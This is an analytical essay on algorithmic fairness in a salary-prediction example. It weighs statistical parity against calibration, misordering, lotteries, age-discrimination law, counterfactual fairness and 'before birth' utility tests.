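Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary machine learning produces calibrated predictions in many settings, even without a calibration constraint. They also prove that the closer a predictor comes to the lowest possible error, the more strongly it violates statistical parity. The two predictors in the salary example fit that pattern.

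The philosopher Brian Hedden has given the best-known defence of calibration. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven statistical criteria, including statistical parity, and argues that none of them is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. The argument relies on an imaginary case. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor reads each label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden considers this predictor perfectly fair, and no other could be expected to do as well. Yet chance can fill the rooms like this:

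| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 12 people at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 people at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The coin predictor violates statistical parity and all the other criteria except calibration, even though heads are equally common in both rooms. As in the salary example, the cause is a difference in predictability. The coins in room A are fairly predictable, as juniors' skills are, while those in room B are closer to even. If the coin predictor is fair to room B, the unconstrained predictor could be fair to seniors even though it violates parity.

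Calibration survives this example, but that alone does not show that it matters. Hedden also argues that a score should have the same evidential value for everyone who receives it. If a prediction of 0.7 indicates a skill of 0.9 in a junior and 0.5 in a senior, anyone using the prediction needs to know the person's age to interpret it. Hedden notes that fairness may require only that the average outcome for each score be the same in both groups, whether or not it equals the score. The parity predictor fails this weaker requirement too.

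Calibration can conflict with ignoring people's groups. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin that lands heads 10% of the time and everyone in room B has one that lands heads 30% of the time. Calibrated scores then have to depend on the room. Hedden suggests this may be a real dilemma, but would rather take groups into account than give up calibration.

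### Critics of calibration

The most direct criticism of Hedden's argument is that people differ from coins. *People Are Not Coins*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarized, agrees that the criteria Hedden rejects are not necessary for every automated decision system. But it argues that his reasoning does not apply to most systems now in use, and that some of the criteria may be necessary for some of the most common ones.

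Hedden accepts that rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, whereas race and gender can affect both what happens to people and what is in their files. But Hedden replies that one case of a fair predictor violating a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness, even if the case is unrealistic. Violating a criterion can still be evidence that something is wrong.

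The argument also concerns predictions more than decisions. If a fair predictor has bad effects, Hedden would often prefer to correct them elsewhere. For example, a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour could cut taxes for low earners instead of complicating the charge. This is harder in the salary example, where the prediction directly determines pay. An employer could separate the two by adding a fixed allowance to the predicted amount or setting a guaranteed minimum, but any objection to the final salaries would then apply to the pay policy.

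Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is necessary even for decisions about people. He argues that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring implies unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. One possible answer is an explanation of this intuition that doesn't justify it: human interviewers rarely give numerical scores, so nobody notices when the same impression predicts better performance in one group than in another.

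Whether the unconstrained predictor is calibrated also depends on which groups are considered. It is calibrated for juniors and for seniors, but not for seniors with above-average experience, who all get a prediction of 0.5 and have an average skill of 0.75. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, since those groups include people who all have exactly the same skill. Supporters therefore need a reason to care about age groups in particular. The law provides one for protected attributes, but a highly experienced senior may still object to being underrated, even if the errors cancel out across everyone over 40.

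A predictor can also easily achieve calibration by discarding information. The constant predictor is calibrated in both groups, although it assigns the same pay to a brilliant junior and a hopeless one. Calibration therefore cannot explain why the unconstrained predictor would be fairer than the constant one. This does not refute Hedden, who does not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness.

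Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker form of calibration called Spanning. Every calibrated predictor satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

### Paying the less skilled more

Under parity, the less skilled of the two seniors in the earlier table earned more than twice as much as the more skilled one. Many people would find this more objectionable than either salary on its own. A fourth standard therefore counts misordered pairs, in which the less skilled of two people earns more. Räz uses a similar count, known as Kendall's tau distance, to measure how much a change to a predictor alters people's ranking.

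Take a random junior with grade X and a random senior with experience S. Under the unconstrained predictor the senior earns 1/2, so the pair is misordered in two cases:

- X is above 1/2 and S is higher still, so the junior earns more despite being less skilled. This has probability 1/8.
- X is below 1/2 and S is lower still, so the senior earns more despite being less skilled. This also has probability 1/8.

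The total is 1/4. No other rule that pays juniors and seniors different amounts orders such pairs correctly more often, because when X is above 1/2, and only then, the employer's best guess is that the junior is more skilled.

Under the parity predictor, pay rises with the grade in both groups, so whoever has the higher grade earns more. Let G be the senior's grade. The pair is misordered if X lies between G and S, that is, if G < X < S or S < X < G. All three numbers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so each is equally likely to be in the middle. The probability that the pair is misordered is therefore 1/3, whatever the share of juniors.

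| Pair | Misordered, unconstrained | Misordered, parity |
|---|---|---|
| Two juniors | 0% | 0% |
| A junior and a senior | 25% | 33.3% |
| Two seniors | 0% (always tied) | 50% |
| Any two candidates | 12.5% | 29.2% |

Parity also makes the mistakes more serious. When a junior and a senior are ranked in the wrong order, their skills differ by 1/6 on average under the unconstrained predictor and by 1/4 under parity. The difference can be almost 1 under parity, but it cannot exceed 1/2 without the constraint, because one of the two people earns 1/2 and the junior's skill lies between that amount and the senior's skill.

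One objection is that the unconstrained predictor avoids misordering seniors only because it ranks them all equally. A quarter of all pairs are pairs of seniors, and in these the more skilled person earns no more than the other. Parity breaks these ties, correctly half of the time. As a result, the more skilled person earns more in 70.8% of all pairs under parity, compared with 62.5% without it. Someone who counts correct orderings instead of misorderings would therefore prefer the parity predictor.

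Counting only misorderings also has the odd consequence of making the constant predictor the fairest of the three rules. It gives everyone the same prediction, so it never ranks a less skilled person above a more skilled one.

It is reasonable to give ties half credit, since someone who cares equally about correct and reversed orderings would value a tie as much as a fair coin toss between them. The unconstrained predictor then scores 75%, the highest score possible with the employer's information, while the parity predictor scores 70.8% and the constant predictor 50%. People who think paying a skilled person less than an unskilled one is worse than paying them the same should give ties more than half credit. This widens the unconstrained predictor's lead over the parity predictor, but the constant predictor overtakes the unconstrained one if a tie is worth more than five-sixths of a correct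 ordering.

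## Whether pay by lot is unfair

Rychener and colleagues object that a senior's high salary under the parity predictor is like winning a lottery. But institutions sometimes use lotteries because they seem fair. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) mentions public schools and medical schools that admitted students by lot, and lotteries for COVID-19 treatments. Anyone who makes this objection therefore needs to explain why a lottery can be fair for a school place but not for a salary.

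### Broome's theory of claims

The philosopher John Broome's theory provides one. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome asks when fairness requires a random choice between candidates for a scarce good, and argues that utilitarianism does not give an adequate answer. In "Fairness" (1990), he bases the answer on claims. A person has a claim to a good if someone owes it to them, for example because of a need, a right or a debt of gratitude. Not every need creates a claim. In an example from Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim to one from a neighbour they have helped, but hardly from anyone else.

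According to Broome, fairness requires that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". Equal claims should get equal satisfaction, and weaker claims should get less than stronger ones, but still something. Because fairness for Broome is purely a comparison between people, it is perfectly fair if two people with equal claims both get nothing. It may still be wrong, because claims also ought to be met, but Broome treats that as a separate requirement. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, sees problems with separating these requirements.

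Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single kidney. A doctor who picks one treats equal claims unequally. Giving the kidney to nobody would treat the patients equally but waste it. Tossing a coin gives them equal chances but an unequal result, so it is fairer than picking one and less fair than wasting the kidney. The doctor should therefore use a lottery only if the benefit of saving someone outweighs the remaining unfairness. Piller stresses that a chance of a kidney is not a share of a kidney, because one patient still gets no kidney.

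When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, no lottery should put the life at risk. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery here, because it would be very unfair if the much weaker claim won. If the claims were nearly equal, a weighted lottery could be fairer than always favouring the slightly stronger one.

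### Dividing a salary

Unlike a kidney, a salary can be divided. Suppose an employer has a total of 1 to spend on two seniors, each with an expected skill of 0.5. Their claims are equal, and the employer can pay each of them 0.5. A draw would give them equal chances, but it might pay one 0.7 and the other 0.3. Tossing a coin for a kidney saves a life that would be lost if neither patient received it. A draw for pay doesn't increase the seniors' total, so equal pay is better on Broome's theory.

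A single vacancy is more like the kidney. If two indistinguishable seniors apply, the employer can hire one or neither, and a draw is the fairest way to fill the job. Pay can also come in indivisible pieces. A firm might need one manager at a salary of 0.7 and one assistant at 0.3, and if neither post can be shared, it could reasonably draw lots for them. The employer in the salary example has no such reason to draw lots, because it can set any salary between 0 and 1.

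This conclusion depends on what candidates have a claim to, which Broome's theory does not specify. If they have a claim to be paid in proportion to their expected skill, the unconstrained predictor is perfectly fair. With equal numbers of juniors and seniors, the parity predictor pays a junior with a grade of 0.1 three times their expected skill, and a junior with a grade of 0.9 78% of it.

If everyone who does the job has an equal claim to pay, however, the constant predictor is perfectly fair. The parity predictor is then closer to the ideal than the unconstrained predictor, because the variance of pay across all candidates is 1/48 instead of 1/24. Parity reduces inequality among juniors more than it increases inequality among seniors. But an employer who accepted this view would have no reason to stop at parity and should pay everyone the same.

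### Chances before the draw and pay after it

A lottery can be fair in its chances and unfair in its results. The two predictors do well on different comparisons, and under parity it also matters whether the employer sets seniors' pay by a real draw or by their grades:

| Comparison | Unconstrained | Parity by draw | Parity by grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seniors' chances when they apply | Equal | Equal | Unequal |
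| Two seniors' pay | Equal | Unequal | Unequal |
| Juniors' and seniors' chances before anyone knows their grade | Unequal | Equal | Equal |

The last comparison resembles a test that Rychener and colleagues propose later in the same preprint. They ask readers to judge a rule "before birth", without knowing their own grade, age group or preferences. They say it is natural to call the rule fair if people in both groups can expect the same satisfaction from their pay, for every way of valuing pay in a chosen set.

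Someone might be satisfied only with a salary above 0.6. Under the unconstrained predictor, 40% of juniors and no seniors earn that much, while under the parity predictor 30% of each group do. For someone who needs more than 0.4, the unconstrained predictor is better for seniors, because all seniors earn enough but only 60% of juniors do. Under the parity predictor, 70% of each group earn enough. However people value pay, both groups fare equally well under the parity predictor, because pay has the same distribution in each.

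The preprint therefore contains a standard by which the parity predictor is fairer, although it claims that no reasonable standard of this kind exists. The standard it contains is seriously limited because, like parity itself, it does not depend on who gets which salary within a group.

Someone who thinks every senior's claim to correct pay deserves a chance might prefer a draw to the unconstrained predictor, even though the draw's mistakes are larger on average. Suppose pay is roughly correct if it is within 0.05 of a person's skill. The unconstrained predictor pays a tenth of seniors correctly, always those with skill between 0.45 and 0.55. A draw also pays a tenth correctly on average, but it gives everyone with skill between 0.3 and 0.7 a 20% chance. The most skilled seniors would gain nothing, since those with skill above 0.8 have no chance of correct pay under either rule.

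### Real draws and irrelevant grades

The published parity predictor uses seniors' grades instead of drawing lots. Drawing lots would be just as accurate and would give every senior the same chance. Under the published predictor, a senior with a grade of 0.1 is certain to get 0.3.

Saunders contrasts random procedures with contests of skill, which can also count as lotteries in a broad sense. A college exam is a contest of skill. For seniors, it tested something the job no longer requires, and they took it long before they could know it would determine their pay at 55.

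The grade does have one advantage. A candidate can check the formula, while a draw requires them to trust whoever runs it.

The difference between pay by grade and pay by lot grows with repetition. Suppose the employer sets pay every year for ten years. If it uses grades, a tenth of seniors earn 0.3 or less every year. If it holds a new draw each year, a senior's chance of averaging 0.3 or less is about 1 in 3.6 million. (Ten random numbers between 0 and 1 would have to add up to 1 or less, which has a probability of 1/10!.) The standard deviation of seniors' average pay falls from 0.144 to 0.046. Equal chances in each draw therefore lead to nearly equal average pay over ten years. A single draw that fixed pay for life would leave it as unequal as grades do.

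### The same losers everywhere

Employers can also repeat one another's decisions. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether arbitrary decisions wrong the people they affect. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on one in which a procedure is arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's own goals badly. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is arbitrary in this sense.

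They conclude that a single arbitrary employer wrongs no one unless some other right is involved, such as when the employer has promised to use certain criteria or rejects someone because of their race. Without such a right, a rejected borrower would have to argue that the lender owes it to borrowers to pursue its own profits efficiently, which is an odd duty. An employer that announced it would pay for skill might therefore wrong seniors by paying them for grades, but the wrong would be breaking the promise.

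It is also debatable whether paying by grade is arbitrary in this sense. An employer that cares only about accuracy would do better to pay every senior 1/2, but if it also wants parity, no other rule serves its goals better than paying by grade.

Creel and Hellman do object when many employers make the same arbitrary choice. They imagine a hiring algorithm whose training data include a few graduates of Williams College who all happened to be bad employees. The algorithm then rejects everyone from Williams. If one employer uses it, that is merely a nuisance to these graduates, but if most employers do, they lose a large part of their opportunities. The concern is realistic, since Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring tools. Using separate suppliers may not solve the problem, because different algorithms trained on the same data can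 make the same mistakes.

In the salary example, every employer that looks for the most accurate age-blind predictor will find the same formula, so the same seniors will be badly paid everywhere. Low pay is less serious than exclusion, which is what worries Creel and Hellman. But the example can be changed so that employers hire only people with predictions above 0.6. The table shows the share of seniors whom every employer rejects:

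| Rule | 1 employer | 3 employers | 10 employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained predictor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity by grade | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Parity by separate draws | 70% | 34% | 3% |

The unconstrained predictor, which seemed the fairest way to set seniors' pay, excludes every senior when the good is a job. Creel and Hellman think systematic exclusion needs a justification even when the algorithm is not arbitrary. Employers who use this predictor could at least say they are hiring the people with the highest expected skill. Paying or hiring seniors by grade has no comparable justification apart from parity itself. Creel and Hellman recommend making algorithms less uniform in their effects, partly by adding randomness.

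### Lotteries for scarce jobs

Jain and colleagues develop the case for randomness by applying Broome's theory to scarce, indivisible goods. They add that employers and hospitals are usually uncertain how strong people's claims are. Always choosing the candidate with the highest score treats an uncertain estimate as exact. This can be especially unfair to people whose files contain little useful information, such as the seniors.

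In the basic lottery, a candidate's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If a junior with a grade of 0.9 and a senior with an expected skill of 0.5 compete for a job, the junior has a 64% chance of getting it and the senior has a 36% chance. A senior who faced the same competition at three employers would have a 27% chance of being rejected by all of them, instead of certain rejection. The employer is considerably worse off, since the expected skill of the person hired falls from 0.9 to 0.76.

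Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. The strongest candidates get half of the places outright, and a weighted lottery among the next strongest fills the rest. In one simulation, the strength of candidates' claims followed a bell curve, and a quarter of the candidates could be selected. The partial lottery reduced the expected benefit to the decision-maker by 2%. With three or more decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected fell by more than 20%.

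They also tested the idea on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, where the task was to choose a quarter for help with finding work. When they chose the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those chosen had stayed unemployed for at least a year. Filling half of the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this rate by only 0.8%.

Jain and colleagues do not want lotteries for every decision. A criminal court, for example, must judge each defendant separately, because defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals. Their argument also does not support setting pay by lot, since it concerns goods that people either get or do not get.

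### What people think of coin tosses

Many people dislike lotteries even for indivisible goods. Keren and Teigen (2010) ran ten experiments on this in *Decisions by coin toss*, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, 119 students read about a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man critically injured in a car accident. The hospital had only one free place in intensive care. The man had caused the accident, but he had longer to live. One group judged whether the reasons for saving each person were equally strong, and another chose to save the woman, save the man, or toss a coin.

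Later experiments asked which decision was fairest, or used other dilemmas:

| Dilemma | Judged the reasons equally strong | Chose a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care, asked about fairness | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney for one of two patients | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

In the first three cases, far fewer people chose the coin than thought the reasons were balanced. In the last two, where less was at stake, the differences were not statistically significant. None of the dilemmas was about pay or allowed people to divide the good, so the experiments do not show what people would think of the parity predictor.

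Students did not rate a coin toss highly for fairness even when they had no reason to prefer either person. In another experiment, they rated both the original dilemma and a version in which the victims were two middle-aged women and nothing favoured either. For the coin toss in the two-women version, students who rated that version first gave an average fairness rating of 3.5 out of 10, while those who had already rated the original dilemma gave 5.3.

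The wording had a large effect. In an experiment with 152 students, 30% agreed to toss a coin for the place in intensive care, 67% agreed to use "a random device", and 78% agreed to give both victims an equal chance, though the three options are much the same. Rychener and colleagues also describe the parity predictor in two ways, first writing that juniors and seniors have "the same prospects of being hired into a particular salary band" and then comparing a senior's high salary to a lottery win. Their objection may be persuasive partly because of the word "lottery".

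Keren and Teigen also found that people do not consider a coin a bad randomiser. When 242 participants had to assume that the doctors would use some random procedure, they preferred the coin to drawing a name, drawing a room number or asking a nurse to decide, and also ranked it fairest. Participants were more willing to accept a coin toss when they had reason to distrust the person deciding. In the kidney dilemma, the coin's average acceptability rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was a distant relative of one of the patients.

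## Standards by which the parity predictor is fairer

If even one reasonable standard favours the parity predictor, the claim that it is no fairer "by any reasonable standard" is false. Candidates include the "before birth" test in the same preprint and standards from employment law, causal theories of fairness and surveys of the public. The calculations again use equal numbers of juniors and seniors.

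### Equal prospects

Without the constraint, 40% of juniors and no seniors earn more than 0.6, while under parity 30% of each group do. So all high earners are juniors under the unconstrained predictor, while half of high earners are seniors under parity. Someone who objects to a workplace where nobody over 40 is well paid has a reason to prefer the parity predictor.

This reason does not depend on which seniors are well paid. A related standard does take skill into account. Rychener and colleagues list it beside statistical parity under the name equal opportunity, and it compares only those members of each group who have a good true outcome. It applies to yes/no outcomes, but it fits the salary example if skill above some bar counts as a good outcome and pay above the same bar counts as a good result:

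| Bar | Rule | Skilled juniors paid above the bar | Skilled seniors paid above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Unconstrained predictor | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | Parity predictor | 75% | 30% |
| 0.4 | Unconstrained predictor | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | Parity predictor | 100% | 70% |

With the bar at 0.6, parity narrows the gap between skilled juniors and skilled seniors from 100 percentage points to 45. With the bar at 0.4, parity creates a 30-point gap where there was none. By the standard of equal opportunity, the parity predictor is therefore fairer for good salaries and the unconstrained predictor is fairer for adequate ones.

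The obvious objection is that parity gives seniors a share of the good salaries without identifying the skilled seniors. The seniors who earn more than 0.6 are no more skilled than seniors in general.

Parity also removes seniors' protection from low pay. No senior earns less than 0.5 without parity, but half do with it, and 30% earn less than 0.4. Equal prospects include an equal chance of a low salary, and it is hard to see why seniors should want that.

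It is still reasonable to want equal prospects, at least for people who care how a group is represented at each pay level. They can want this without believing that parity makes seniors better off.

### One rule for all ages

The preprint itself supports another standard. Rychener and colleagues write that where discrimination is "undesired or legally forbidden", one should look for predictors that "make no use of" the protected attribute. The parity predictor meets this requirement, but the unconstrained predictor applies one rule to people up to 40 and another to people over 40. A junior with a grade of 0.9 earns 0.9, while a senior with the same grade earns 0.5, even though the employer's files on the two differ only in age.

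The parity predictor is also the most accurate age-blind predictor, so an employer could arrive at it by deleting the age column, without trying to satisfy statistical parity. Ignoring age therefore produces the seniors' lottery just as imposing parity does. Anyone who considers the lottery unfair should also object to age-blind pay in this example, unless the employer learns about experience.

Deleting the age column does not always hide age, however. In the salary example, age cannot be inferred from grades, but it could be inferred from a graduation year. Lipton and colleagues point out that when the other features fully determine the attribute, a rule that formally ignores it can do anything that a rule using it can do. They argue that the law should be no less suspicious of such a rule. For example, an "age-blind" predictor given graduation years could still give every senior 0.5.

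The argument against blindness is that using the same formula for everyone is not equal treatment when the same evidence means different things for different people. A grade of 0.9 is proof of high skill in a junior but is no evidence of a senior's skill. On this view, the unconstrained predictor does apply one rule to everyone, because it pays each person according to expected skill. The disagreement is over whether equal treatment requires using the same formula for everyone or paying everyone according to expected skill, and discrimination law faces the same question.

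### Age discrimination in US and EU law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. As Lipton and colleagues explain, disparate treatment covers decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic and intentional discrimination through a proxy. Disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face but have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Lipton and colleagues warn that a predictor can satisfy the technical versions of these ideas and still break the law.

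The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers and job applicants aged 40 and over, almost the same cutoff as in the salary example. It does not protect younger people from rules that favour older ones. Under the unconstrained predictor, a senior with a grade of 0.9 could complain of disparate treatment, since their pay would be 0.4 higher if they were younger. The parity predictor does not use age as an input and gives both groups the same salary distribution, so seniors would have little basis for complaining of either disparate treatment or disparate impact.

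An age-blind rule can still have a disparate impact. For instance, if colleges had become more generous with grades over the decades, paying people by their college grades would disadvantage older people. In 2005 the Supreme Court extended disparate-impact liability to age in *Smith v. City of Jackson*. Employers can defend themselves by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, but not if the factor they used is age itself. *Disparate Impact and Reasonable Factors Other Than Age* (2012), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, covers this defence.

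Courts disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring such claims. In the leading case, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools made by Workday, a personnel software company, disadvantage older applicants. According to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but accepted the one based on disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Workday argued the act gives applicants no such protection, as two federal appeals courts have held. The judge ruled against Workday and in July 2026 refused to let it appeal before the case continues, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

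The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of their age. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral criterion that puts people of a particular age at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The directive protects the young as well as the old, so a junior with a grade of 0.1 could object to earning 0.1 when a senior with the same grade earns 0.5.

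The directive is more flexible about age than about other attributes. It allows even direct differences of treatment if they serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The unconstrained predictor might still fail this test. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice considered German public-sector contracts that set new employees' pay by age. The court accepted that rewarding experience was a legitimate aim, but held that using age to do so went further than necessary. An employer might instead raise the philosophical disagreement in legal terms, by arguing that a junior and a senior with the same grade are not in a comparable situation because the grade is relevant to only one of them.

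### The four-fifths rule is not a parity mandate

Rychener and colleagues overstate the four-fifths rule when they cite it as a way US authorities enforce statistical parity. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can answer that evidence by showing that its procedure is related to the job. The rule also allows sizeable differences, such as selecting 40% of one group and 32% of another, and it applies to selection rates, not to whole distributions of pay.

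It also does not apply to the salary example. It covers race, sex and ethnic group, and the guidelines that contain it expressly exclude duties under the age discrimination act.

The rule's future is also in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declared the guidelines unconstitutional and objects that they push employers towards racial proportionality. It would require plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity and prove that an equally effective alternative exists. The opinion does not address age, and the Supreme Court treats different treatment based on age with less suspicion than different treatment based on race.

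The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review wrote that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had appeared. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates, because liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines.

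So the law gives the parity predictor some support, but not because it demands parity. Its advantage is that it does not use age.

### If only the candidate's age were different

Causal criteria of fairness concern what would happen if a person's protected attribute changed. The best known is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. A predictor is counterfactually fair if each person would have the same prediction, or the same distribution of predictions, had they belonged to another group.

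To check this, one first infers from a person's file the facts about them that do not depend on the attribute. One then changes the attribute, works out what the file would contain, and applies the predictor to the altered file.

In the salary example, age does not affect grades, so the altered file has the same grade and a different age. For a senior with a grade of 0.9, the results are:

| Rule | Pay as a senior | Pay as a junior |
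|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained predictor | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Parity predictor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Parity with reversed grades for seniors | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Constant predictor | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The parity predictor is counterfactually fair, but the unconstrained predictor is not. The rule that reverses seniors' grades also fails this standard, although it satisfies parity exactly. Counterfactual fairness therefore singles out the published rule, which parity and accuracy together could not do. A counterfactually fair rule must treat juniors and seniors with the same grade alike, and the most accurate rule that does so is the best age-blind predictor.

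Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove a more general connection. They assume that each person has an underlying trait that is independent of the protected attribute and can be determined from the person's file. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to parity among people with the same value of the trait, which is stricter than parity between whole groups. To find the most accurate rule, they average the groups percentile by percentile, as in the theorem for ordinary parity, but separately at each level of the trait. If the trait is the college grade, people with a grade of 0.9 get the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is again 0.7.

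The result depends on the choice of trait. In Generali Lince and colleagues' running example, the trait is a student's ability, and the features are signals such as homework. The closest equivalent in the salary example is skill, which seniors' files do not show. Parity among equally skilled people would require juniors' pay to be as unrelated to their skill as seniors' pay is. Both predictors fail that test, and the constant predictor passes it.

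A stronger objection is that age legitimately changes what a grade shows. The senior with a grade of 0.9 and experience of 0.2 has a skill of 0.2, but as a junior they would have a skill of 0.9, because juniors' skill equals their grade. The unconstrained predictor would pay them more as a junior because they would be better at the job. Even a perfect predictor, which knew everyone's skill and satisfied parity without a constraint, would fail counterfactual fairness, because it would pay this person 0.2 as a senior and 0.9 as a junior.

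A defender of counterfactual fairness could reply that age should not affect pay even when it affects skill. This view is coherent, but it conflicts with the purpose of the salaries in the example, which is to pay people for their skill. Counterfactual fairness is more persuasive when a protected attribute affects the data about someone through discrimination, as gender does in the student example.

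Age also differs from most protected attributes in that people usually belong to both groups in turn. Suppose someone with a grade of 0.9 spends half of their career on each side of 40. Under the unconstrained predictor, they earn 0.9 and then 0.5, an average of 0.7. Under the parity predictor, they earn 0.7 throughout. Each person's career total is the same under both predictors for every grade and any p, provided that people spend a share p of their careers as juniors.

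This weakens the complaint that parity gives seniors random pay, since the unconstrained predictor gives each grade the same lifetime earnings and only distributes them differently over a career. It gives people with grades above 0.5 more of the money before 40, and people with lower grades more of it afterwards. But this argument applies only to people who spend their whole career under one rule. A 55-year-old with a grade of 0.1 who is newly moved to the parity predictor loses pay now and gets nothing back for earlier years.

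### Choosing before birth

The "before birth" test comes with a formal result. Let ψ be a utility function, which turns a salary into a number for how satisfied someone is with it. Rychener and colleagues choose a set of such functions and call a rule fair up to a tolerance ε if, for every ψ in the set:

|average ψ(pay) among juniors − average ψ(pay) among seniors| ≤ ε

Their Lemma 3.9 states that this is equivalent to keeping a certain distance between the two groups' pay distributions at or below ε. The set of utility functions determines which distance. The Kolmogorov distance corresponds to people who care only whether their pay is above or below some line. The simplest Wasserstein distance corresponds to everyone whose satisfaction never changes faster than their pay.

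Under the unconstrained predictor, these distances are 0.5 and 0.25. The 0.25 figure comes from the odd preference of someone who wants pay as far as possible from 0.5 in either direction. If the set contained only people who never prefer less pay to more, the largest difference would be 0.125. Under parity, all these differences are zero.

Equal satisfaction is not the same as high satisfaction, however. A rule that paid everyone nothing would pass the test too. Someone choosing a rule before birth would also want to know how well they could expect to do:

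| Value placed on a salary | Juniors, unconstrained | Seniors, unconstrained | Both groups, parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salary itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its square root | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.699 |
| Its square | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.271 |
| 1 if above 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

The square root describes people who dislike risk, because each further increase in pay is worth less to them than the one before. For them, parity raises juniors' expected satisfaction from 0.667 to 0.699 and lowers seniors' from 0.707 to 0.699. Seniors, the group that parity supposedly protects, lose because parity replaces their certain salary of 0.5 with a gamble that has the same average.

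A person who did not know their age group would still choose parity. With an even chance of being a junior or a senior, their expected satisfaction is 0.687 under the unconstrained predictor and 0.699 under parity. Anyone who dislikes risk would make the same choice, whatever their utility function or the share of juniors. Each salary under the parity predictor is the average of what juniors and seniors with that grade earn under the unconstrained predictor, weighted by group size, and people who dislike risk prefer a guaranteed average to a gamble between the two amounts.

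This is probably the best argument that the parity predictor is fairer, since choosing without knowing one's own position is a familiar test of fairness and most people dislike large risks to their income. People who love risk, such as those in the table who value the square of their salary, would choose the unconstrained predictor. The argument's weakness is that it supports the constant predictor even more strongly, since that predictor gives everyone a satisfaction of 0.707. The constant predictor also gives both groups equal prospects, ignores age and is counterfactually fair. These standards can therefore rank the parity predictor above the unconstrained one, but preferring it to the constant one requires a concern for accuracy.

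### Asking for less than full parity

Some supporters of full parity might accept a weaker requirement. If they want only equal average pay, they have no reason to change the unconstrained predictor, because it already gives both groups an average pay of 0.5.

They could also go part of the way. Suppose the employer moves everyone's salary a fraction t of the distance from the unconstrained predictor to the parity predictor:

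pay = (1 − t) × unconstrained pay + t × parity pay

Every salary then differs from the unconstrained one by t times as much as it would under full parity. The added error depends on the squares of these differences, so it is t² times the error that full parity adds. The average gap between juniors and seniors at the same percentile shrinks to 1 − t of its original size. Halving the gap therefore adds only a quarter of the error that full parity adds, and removing the other half adds the remaining three quarters.

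| t | Added error | Average gap | Kolmogorov distance | Pay of seniors with grades of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0013 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.0052 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.0208 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

The first steps seem to achieve a lot for little loss, although less so by the Kolmogorov distance, which falls by only a third at t = 0.5. The lottery among seniors shrinks but does not disappear, because for any t above zero their grades determine who earns more, so half of all pairs of seniors are still in the wrong order.

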